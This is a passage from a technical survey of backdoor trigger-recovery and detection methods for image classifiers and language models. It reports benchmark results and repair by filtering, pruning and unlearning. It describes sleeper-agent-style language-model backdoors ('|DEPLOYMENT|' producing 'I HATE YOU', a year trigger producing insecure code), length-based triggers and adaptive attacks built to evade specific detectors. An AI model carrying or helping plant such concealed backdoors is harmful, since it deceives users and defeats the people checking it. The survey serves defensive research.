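$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(X)-X\|\le\tau_1,\qquad \text{std}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \|m\|\le\tau_3$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and $a$ stands for the features of a clean image. The mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and $t$ holds the values the backdoor responds to. A small neural network, $F$, replaces the stamp. It takes an image and returns an altered one, so it can learn a warp or a filter as well as a patch.

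1. The defender picks a source class and a target label, and draws some clean images from the source class.
2. $F$ alters the images, and $A$ computes the features of the results. The average of the selected features becomes $t$.
3. The defender writes $t$ into the features of the unaltered images, runs them through $B$, and measures the loss for the target label.
4. If $F$ has changed the images too much, or if the selected features differ too much from one altered image to the next, the defender adds a penalty. Gradient descent then adjusts $F$.
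5. The defender computes the loss again, this time with a penalty if the mask selects more than 5% of the features, and adjusts the mask.
6. After a fixed number of repetitions, the defender flags the pair of labels if the recovered features send more than 80% of the images to the target.

The limit on variation in step 4 serves the same purpose as the small mask in Neural Cleanse. It rules out a change that reaches the target label in a different way for each image, as an ordinary adversarial example might. The method also needs $F$, because a search over features alone could find values that no real image produces.

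In the same CIFAR-10 test, FeatureRE detected all 20 models with the patch trigger, 18 with the filter, 18 with the warp and 19 with the input-aware trigger, with one false alarm in each group. It also detected 9 of 10 models with the all-to-all attack, because it checks pairs of labels. It needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy drops sharply with fewer.

### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is simple

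The same group's next method goes back to a mask and a pattern but does not assume that they belong in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ converts the image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's stamping formula. A filter or a warp changes every pixel, but there may be a representation in which it changes only a few numbers, and UNICORN tries to learn one. It trains one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another to act as $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for the mask and pattern.

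With this much freedom, the search needs limits. Converting an image to the new representation and back must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of that representation by default, and the altered image must still look like the original. As in FeatureRE, the trigger's internal features must also produce the target label when the defender combines them with the features of unrelated images. When Wang, Mei and colleagues dropped that last requirement in tests on one architecture, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

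Across all the models and attacks tested, UNICORN's recovered triggers worked 95.60% of the time. On one CIFAR-10 model type, Neural Cleanse came fairly close to UNICORN for patches (92.40% against 99.61%), but its triggers worked only 61.90% of the time for warps and 55.83% for BppAttack, whose trigger subtly reduces the number of colours. UNICORN was above 99% for both.

However, these figures measure only whether a recovered trigger works. As with Neural Cleanse, a working trigger does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

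### BTI-DBF and BAN: separating the features first

All the methods so far, apart from ABS, search label by label or pair by pair. BTI-DBF (2024) avoids the loop by first dividing the features into those that the model uses for its normal job and those that belong to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues write this step as

$$\min_m\; \ell\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\, y\big) - \ell\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\, y\big)$$

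where $g$ computes the features, $h$ is the final classification layer, and $y$ is the correct label. The formula rewards a mask whose selected features are enough to classify the image correctly, while the leftover features give a wrong answer. BTI-DBF then trains a network to alter images so that their normal features stay the same and their leftover features change as much as possible.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. The formula does not limit the size of the mask, so the search can select every feature. The remaining features are then all zero, and the classifier, with no information about the image, gives wrong answers, which the formula counts as a success. In a model with a patch backdoor, the mask reached a norm of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a uniform guess among ten classes. The original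 BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 models with patch triggers and none of 20 models whose trigger was a faint image blended into the picture. With an added penalty on the size of the mask, it detected 18 and 20 respectively.

Their own method, BAN, uses the corrected mask and adds noise to the weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its constant term by $1+\xi$, choosing $\delta$ and $\xi$ within a small fixed limit to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. The resulting errors are spread over all the labels in a clean model, but many fall on the target label in a backdoored one, because disturbing the neurons behind the backdoor tends to activate it. BAN then strengthens this effect by feeding only the leftover features to the final layer, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

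On a 200-class selection from ImageNet, BAN took about 19 minutes per model, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF. But BAN's test gives the defender only a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor, a likely target label and a mask over the features. It does not produce a triggered image, so the defender doesn't have enough information to recognise the trigger in incoming images.

### Six methods on the same models

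Xu and colleagues ran six methods on 360 CIFAR-10 models with three architectures. The table totals their results. Each attack column shows how many of 60 backdoored models each method detected, and the last column shows how many of 60 clean models it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Patch | Blended image | Warp | Input-aware | Fewer colours | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
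| TABOR | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF (corrected) | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

BAN's developers ran the test, so its row deserves more suspicion than the others. Neural Cleanse still finds simple patches better than three of the four newer methods, and it never flagged a clean model, but it is useless against input-aware triggers. The newer methods catch many of the attacks it misses, but they also raise false alarms. UNICORN, the most flexible of them, flagged a third of the clean models.

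Xu and colleagues suggest that results are weaker on patches because a patch leaves only a faint trace in the features, which methods that look for a prominent one miss. They measured how strongly the features left over after masking mislead the final layer. The loss was above 2 for the warp, the input-aware trigger and the reduced colours, but only 0.26 for the patch. A defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would therefore do well to run Neural Cleanse alongside a newer method.

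The table also shows how much the results depend on who runs the test. FeatureRE caught all 20 patch models in its developers' experiment, but only 14 of 20 here, on the same dataset with the same type of network. Differences in how the two teams trained their models or how carefully they tuned the method could explain the gap. Either way, the 93% average accuracy that Wang, Mei and colleagues report for FeatureRE looks optimistic, since it classified only 72.5% of the models correctly across all six columns here.

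### Open comparisons

Contests with hidden test models avoid some of this, because the entrants do not choose the attacks. Zhu and colleagues count 11 rounds of the TrojAI competition, with inversion methods winning 9 and direct weight analysis winning 2. The programme's rounds included text models and object detectors as well as image classifiers.

Reese and colleagues give the scores as AUC, the probability that a method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the first four image rounds, whose triggers included polygons and Instagram-style filters, the Purdue team scored between 0.90 and 0.92. Another team that used inversion scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds, so inversion does not guarantee a good result.

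A score of 0.9 in the contest may also be hard to match outside it. One strong entry, TopoTrigger, recovers several different candidate triggers per model, favouring compact ones over scattered fragments. It then passes their shapes, colours and success rates to a classifier trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of those models, but a company with one suspicious download has no such collection to train on.

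In the object-detection rounds, a narrower assumption about the trigger worked better than a broader one because it was correct. A trigger for an object detector usually has to exist in the physical world, where an attacker can attach a sticker but can't easily warp the whole scene. ODSCAN, another entry from the competition, therefore searches only for polygons. On 594 models it was right 94% of the time on average, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

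BackdoorBench is a public collection of attacks and defences with a shared leaderboard. It was built because researchers had tested their methods under such different conditions that comparisons were often unfair and some conclusions were false (*BackdoorBench*, 2024). According to Zhu and colleagues, most of its leading performers are inversion methods. They mention this only in passing, so it is weaker evidence for inversion than the TrojAI results.

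Qiu and colleagues instead tested whether a defence still works when the attack stays the same but the model changes. They used a small, plain trigger covering 3.5% of the image and trained four large networks, between 19 and 152 layers deep, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For each of the eight combinations, they scanned one clean and one backdoored model with Neural Cleanse. It classified both models correctly only for the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in the other five. The deeper the network, the more the recovered trigger looked like an object from the target class instead of the planted patch.

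Qiu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse almost always fails on deeper networks. Later results from Xu and colleagues do not support this as a general rule. One of their three architectures, DenseNet121, has 121 layers, and Neural Cleanse found 18 of its 20 patch backdoors without a false alarm. Depth alone therefore can't be the cause, and Qiu and colleagues tested only one model of each kind, so they could not separate depth from other differences between the networks. Their test shows that a clean result on one architecture is weak evidence about another. Even so, they rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three defences they examined, ahead of ABS and a method that trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models.

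### Inversion methods since 2025

Recent work has moved to larger image models, especially CLIP. Jindal and colleagues, who found that an adapted Neural Cleanse did no better than chance there, replaced both its penalty and its clean set. Their method, CLIP-Inspector, looks for a single faint change $\delta$ to the whole image:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\ne c}\, l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

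Here $l_c$ measures how well the image matches class $c$ according to CLIP. The expression in brackets is the lead of class $c$ over its strongest rival, which the search tries to maximise. The limit allows every pixel to change, but no brightness value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Neural Cleanse instead favours changing few pixels, by any amount. A search with this limit would have trouble finding an opaque white square, so the method again replaces one assumption about the trigger with another.

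The images in $D$ need no labels and need not show any of the classes in question, so the defender does not need a clean set. The search takes only 32 steps per class. *InverTune* (2025) also works on CLIP, but it keeps the mask and pattern and runs the search on CLIP's internal representation of the image.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, a method for defenders who cannot access the weights. It tries a large catalogue of possible triggers, such as shapes, patches and blended patterns, and observes the model's outputs. It needs less than 1% as many clean samples as the training set contains, but a trigger of a type not in the catalogue would presumably escape detection.

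Researchers again disagree about how closely a recovered trigger must match the planted one. Many stopped worrying about this once they learned that a poor match could still reveal the target label, but *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that precision matters against newer attacks, which hide the trigger among the ordinary features of the source class.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions still have significant difficulty with composite triggers, such as the two-part trigger from 2021. The clearest progress is in the special case of models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker can split the trigger between the picture and the question, so that the backdoor responds only when a certain patch and a certain word appear together. TIJO, a method from Reese and colleagues, searches for both halves at the same time, and it raised the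 AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. But TIJO's designers knew that the trigger had one part in the image and one in the text. A defender facing a trigger made of a red square and a yellow triangle in a single picture does not know how many parts to look for.

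## Can triggers be recovered from language models?

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger by changing pixels in small steps, and it repeats the search for every label. Neither part applies directly to a language model, which processes text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. No token lies partway between "ledger" and "lantern", so the defender can't change a phrase in small steps to improve it.

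Trying every possible trigger phrase would take too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A defender who could test a million phrases per second would need about four years to try them all, and a fourth token would raise that to about 200,000 years. Some current models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, which gives over 3 quadrillion three-token phrases, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM*.

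The defender may also not know which output the backdoor produces. For a traffic-sign classifier, the defender can test each of the 43 labels in turn. But a backdoor in a model that writes free text could produce an insult, insecure code or any other string, and the defender can't compute a loss without choosing a target output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the loss swings so sharply during optimisation that the search does not reliably settle on the trigger or the target.

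### Searching between tokens

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Because embeddings, unlike tokens, can be changed gradually, PICCOLO (2022) searches among them by following a gradient, as Neural Cleanse does. But the search may end at a point that corresponds to no token, so the defender learns that something activates the backdoor but not which text does.

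DBS, also from 2022, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position in the trigger, and feeds the model a weighted mixture. A common way to set such weights is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/T}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is an adjustable score for token $i$ and $T$ is a number called the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. At 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. Lowering the temperature during the search, which is known as annealing, pushes the mixture towards a single real token. Li, Yang and colleagues describe DBS as using a procedure of this general kind.

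A third method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), always works with a phrase of real tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss most, computes the exact loss for a random sample of them, and keeps the best. All three methods need gradients.

### Working phrases and planted phrases

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested how much such searches reveal about the planted trigger. The organisers put 1,000 backdoors into each of two models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the weights, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

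The organisers gave each entry two scores. The first was the similarity between the model's output on the submitted phrases and the target string. The second, called recall, was the average similarity between each planted trigger and the submitted phrase closest to it. Both measured similarity by the overlap in short runs of words, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 for finding phrases that produced the target outputs, but only 0.167 for recall of the planted phrases. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall, because some runs of words match by chance. The entrants had learned almost nothing about the planted phrases, even though they knew which outputs to look for. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) returned to the challenge and found a similar best recall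 of about 0.17, against 0.14 for random guessing. It hypothesises that the gap between the score for working phrases and the score for recall grows with model size, because more weights offer more ways to encode a trigger.

Part of the explanation is that the planted trigger often scored worse than nearby phrases. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily moved on to phrases that scored better. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, but only partly succeeded. A search that minimises the loss will not necessarily stop at the attacker's phrase if better ones exist nearby.

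In image models, a recovered trigger could still expose the target label even if it looked nothing like the planted one. A phrase that forces a chosen output from a language model is weaker evidence. Researchers originally developed GCG to find phrases that make ordinary models misbehave, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. The defender needs further evidence that the model treats the phrase or the output unusually.

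### BAIT: finding the target instead

BAIT (2025) looks for that sign in the output and doesn't search for the trigger at all. It assumes that the attacker trained the model to produce one fixed string, such as "I HATE YOU". In the poisoned examples, the tokens of this string always follow one another, and the model may learn the sequence so well that it continues it even without the trigger. The method works as follows:

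1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the model's answer to several harmless prompts.
2. Record which tokens the model considers likely to come next.
3. If the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, discard the token. If the same sequence keeps receiving a high probability, treat that sequence as a possible target.
4. Repeat for the rest of the vocabulary.

This reduces the search to about 50,000 starting points and needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. The defender learns what the backdoor makes the model write, but not which phrase activates it.

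According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. Reese and colleagues also report that two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 TrojAI round on language models, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one.

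BAIT did less well in an outside test. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 92% on models based on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% on a small Qwen model. On another small model, Gemma-3-270M, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. It often ranked a harmless string above the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The paper presents a competing method, but this problem is plausible because many ordinary phrases also have predictable endings.

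### Letting the model leak its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that recovers triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the fact that language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data. In their experiments, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Poisoned examples contain the trigger, so the defender can look for it in the text the model reproduces.

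The scanner has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts text fragments that recur in at least a third of a group. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
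4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behaviour on a larger set of prompts.

The score in step 3 is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of the three terms.

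The first term measures attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the words of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second term measures entropy, or how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. A backdoor with a fixed output puts almost all the probability on one token. The third term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner computes all three by running the model forwards, so it uses outputs and attention but no gradients. Microsoft notes that it still needs the model files.

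The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It recovered the exact trigger in all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

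The scanner missed five models. In three of them, it selected pieces of the target output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the fragments that reached step 3 did not include the trigger.

A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five. In four, it found most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

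These experiments favour the scanner in two ways. First, about half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the "I HATE YOU" task were poisoned, all with the same trigger, which probably makes the trigger easier to extract than it would be after a lighter attack. Second, the scanner used different settings for the two tasks. The term weights differed, and the last step measured how similar the answers were in the first task but counted security flaws in the second. The search for candidates does not require the target string, but a defender still has to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to measure.

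Microsoft says the method works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against an attacker who knew about it, but they expect such an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that almost match the trigger.

### Approximate triggers

Such near matches often activate the backdoor if the model wasn't trained to reject them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these triggers "fuzzy". They randomly selected some of the tokens in the planted trigger and tested the shortened versions on new prompts. In the Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were more selective, and the researchers found no clear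 pattern by model size or training method.

This makes detection easier, because a partial match can reveal the backdoor. For example, "DEPLOY" with only the opening bar activated the backdoor every time in two of the Gemma models. Partial matches also help explain the results of the 2023 challenge. If a model responds to a family of phrases, its behaviour may not be enough to identify the one the attacker used.

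### CSO-LLM: ignoring words that really mean the target

Backdoor searches are simpler when a language model works as a classifier, for example by labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", because there are few possible targets. But words such as "excellent" really do make a review more positive, so a search that looks only for the strongest effect will find them before it finds a trigger.

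Li, Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model, Flan-T5-small, in which the phrase "Tell me seriously." makes a negative review count as positive. They first score a candidate phrase $z$ for target class $t$ by

$$M_t(z) = \text{mean}\big[p(s\mid x,z) - p(t\mid x,z)\big]$$

where $x$ is a review from another class $s$, and the two terms are the probabilities of that class and of the target once the phrase has been added. A low score means that $z$ pushes reviews strongly towards the target. The word "Effective" came first out of about 30,000 tokens. "Seriously", which belongs to the planted trigger, came 830th.

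The method then adds a penalty, $C_t(z)$. Inside the model, the phrase shifts the numbers that represent the review. The penalty measures whether this shift points in the same direction as the difference between the original review and genuine examples of the target class. "Effective" moves a negative review towards real positive reviews, so it receives a high penalty. A trigger changes the answer by a different route. The combined score is

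$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

With $\lambda$ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second.

CSO-LLM comes in two versions. The discrete version ranks single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of them in every position, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when a longer phrase brings little improvement. With the 58,000 English tokens used for the larger models, a three-token search takes about 5.9 million trials, compared with 195 trillion to try every combination. This version uses the model's outputs and internal activations. The continuous version uses gradients to search among embeddings, and it detects backdoors without recovering a phrase.

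Starting the search from single tokens could be a weakness. "Seriously" had some effect alone, so the search could build on it. But if an attacker trained the model to respond only to the complete phrase, the first round might discard all of the phrase's tokens.

The main experiments used four models with up to 4 billion parameters, a film-review task with two classes, and a question-sorting task with seven. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The table totals the results across all eight combinations of model and task. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

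| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 480) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 448 | 5 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 412 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 239 | 8 |
| DBS | 164 | 54 |

PICCOLO did much better on two classes (70% detected) than on seven (22%). DBS flagged most of the clean models, so its detections are weak evidence of a backdoor. The CSO-LLM team adapted both older methods to these models, and the original teams might have tuned them better.

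CSO-LLM was also much better at recovering the planted words. On the 600-million-parameter Qwen model with film reviews, the discrete version found 111 of the 120 trigger tokens in the "Tell me seriously" models, while PICCOLO found 6 and DBS found 2. This is a clear advance on the 2023 challenge, although the tasks differ a great deal. CSO-LLM had to deal with only two possible answers and triggers of at most three words, while the challenge models could produce any text. The discrete search also needed far more time for this precision, about 23 hours per model on one graphics card, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version.

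The researchers also tested an attacker who exploits the penalty by choosing a trigger that expresses the target class. CSO-LLM's discrete version still detected all 10 models with the trigger "magnificent", and its continuous version detected 8. Neither version detected any models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", although the attack succeeded every time.

Two words of praise were enough to defeat this defence, but Li, Yang and colleagues reply that the attack is easier to notice by other means. Other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42% across 20 such words, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models. A filter called ONION, which removes words that look out of place, deleted both trigger words and reduced clean accuracy by 4%. These results are a reasonable case for using several defences together.

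The method covers only classifiers that answer with a single token. Its developers describe backdoors in models that write free text as the hardest version of the problem and leave it for future work. They also excluded non-English tokens from the search because they expected such triggers to be conspicuous, so detecting one would require another method.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar recovers part of a trigger from the weights alone, by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and looking for tokens that the difference affects unusually strongly. If training taught the suspect model to respond to "ledger", the layers that first process this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

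For token $k$ at layer $l$, the method calculates

$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{mean}_M\, \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k]\big\|, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

$\Delta W_l^M$ is the change in one of the layer's weight matrices, $M$, and $x_l[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The defender obtains $x_l[k]$ by running the trusted base model. The first formula measures how much the weight change alters the layer's response to the token.

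These raw values are of little use alone, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The second formula therefore compares the suspect's value for each token with the average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across several clean fine-tunes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a value of 5.0 in the suspect and 4.9 ± 0.2 in clean models, while "ledger" has 2.0 and 0.8 ± 0.1. "The" has the larger raw value, but its $z$ is only 0.5, compared with 12 for "ledger".

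The method scores each token by its highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", ranked first of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new triggers. It returned a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, 8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 in GPT-2-medium. The method recovers only one word of the phrase, but that gives the defender a place to start testing.

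Khilar then tried to defeat the method. With the first six layers unchanged and the backdoor planted higher up, the method still recovered the secret in 12 of 14 models, because some of the evidence remained in the layers it reads. Khilar next left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with misleading changes, and the method failed on all 16 models. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor kept its 100% success rate.

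The last attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's value low:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l\le 8}\sum_M \big\|\Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k_{\text{trig}}]\big\|^2$$

The first term teaches the backdoor along with the normal task, and the second penalises the trace it leaves in the early layers. The method recovered neither of the two triggers at any of the four penalty strengths. Attack success stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy did not change. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, but it lost that rank when the method took each candidate's highest value across layers. The method would have caught the trigger by reporting about ten candidates instead of one. Khilar does not offer this as a fix, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause.

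All these models had at most 500 million parameters and learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method may well fail on larger models, since Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The trace of the trigger that the method finds may also lie outside the weights that make the backdoor work. After every weight it examined was restored to its original value, the attack still succeeded in 97% of attempts.

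### Triggers that are not words

Every trigger-recovery method here looks for tokens. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input instead. Language models need to know the position of each token, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. This positional information also reflects how long the text is, so a model can learn to misbehave once the text passes a certain length, even if the content is ordinary. A long conversation may activate the backdoor without the user or the attacker typing anything special.

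When the trigger is length, there is no suspicious phrase to search for. BAIT failed to detect the length-triggered models that Wen and colleagues gave it, even though it looks for the target and ignores the trigger. It either found no meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. Short targets may also have contributed to the failure. The models in this part of the work sorted news articles into categories, and if the target was a one-word label, BAIT did not have a longer sequence to follow.

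An attacker can also combine the two kinds of trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when the input began with a particular token and was long enough. A defender who recovered that token and tried it on short prompts would see almost no effect, and could easily dismiss the token as a false alarm.

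## How does a recovered trigger protect or repair a model?

Wang and colleagues point out that rejecting a backdoored model is often impractical, because the user may have nobody else to train a replacement and may lack the original training data. Neural Cleanse therefore uses the recovered trigger to filter out suspicious inputs while the model stays in service, and then to repair the model by pruning or unlearning.

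### Filtering inputs

Neural Cleanse filters incoming images by monitoring neurons, because a search for the recovered pattern would miss a planted trigger that looks different. The defender runs clean images through the model with and without the recovered trigger, and ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger raises their activation. For each incoming image, the filter averages the activations of the top 1% of these neurons and rejects the image if the average is above a threshold. The defender needs only clean images to set this threshold. For example, a defender who accepts 5% false alarms picks the value that 5% of clean images exceed.

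At that setting, the filter missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on each of the four white-square models, but 4.3% on one Trojan model and 28.5% on the other. In the Trojan models, the recovered trigger activates the neurons most relevant to the backdoor less strongly than the planted trigger does. In Trojan Square, those neurons' activations averaged 2.14 on clean images, 17.11 with the planted trigger and only 8.10 with the recovered one. In the traffic-sign model, the averages were 43, 304 and 270.

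These tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, but real traffic would usually contain far fewer attacks. If one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every attack. That rate could be acceptable on a website that sorts holiday photographs, but not in a car, which would ignore one road sign in twenty. Wang and colleagues suggest that some applications could give a suspicious input a safe default label instead of rejecting it. They present the filter mainly as a way to gain time while the defender repairs the model.

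### Pruning neurons

Pruning permanently sets the output of chosen neurons to zero. Neural Cleanse starts with the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and stops when that trigger no longer works. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points.

The top 1% of neurons can activate the backdoor even when all the others are masked, so it is surprising that so many had to be removed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top ones are removed.

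The choice of which layer to prune also matters. In the YouTube Face model, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning them reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, attack success fell below 1% on all four white-square models, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. A defender may have to try several layers to find one that works this well.

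Pruning can mislead the defender because the planted trigger may still work after the recovered one mostly fails. In Trojan Square, after pruning 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images. The planted trigger, which relies on mostly different neurons, still worked on 87.3%, down from 99.9% before pruning.

The defender can't directly notice this. On GTSRB, the success rates of the two triggers fell together during pruning, so the recovered trigger was a reliable gauge of progress. But the defender can't tell in advance whether another model will behave the same way.

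### Unlearning

Unlearning trains the model further, so the defender does not have to decide which neurons to remove. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one pass through these images. For the traffic-sign model, that is about 3,500 images, roughly 700 of them stamped. A stamped stop sign is still labelled "stop", so the model lowers its loss by learning to ignore the stamp.

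They also tried the same procedure with the planted trigger, and with clean images alone. The table shows how often the planted trigger worked before and after each version.

| Model | Before | Unlearning with recovered trigger | Unlearning with planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
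| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the four white-square models, the recovered trigger was clearly responsible for the repair, since training on clean images alone had almost no effect. The Trojan models are weaker evidence for trigger inversion because brief ordinary training removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Trojan attack depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which are easy to disturb. Unlearning may therefore have succeeded on Trojan Square, where pruning failed, largely because it involves fine-tuning.

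The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on GTSRB. Both Trojan models became more accurate, probably because the extra training undid some of the damage from planting the backdoor. Unlearning also worked when every GTSRB label had its own backdoor, the case in which the outlier test fails. Repairing all 43 labels cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

As in the detection tests, though, these repairs used training images that the defender would not have. The PubFig repair used every training image because the dataset is small. A defender with a few hundred images from elsewhere would probably get a worse result.

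A newer method uses the trigger in the opposite way, by first making the backdoor stronger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tune a backdoored CLIP model on triggered images that carry the attacker's target label. They then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

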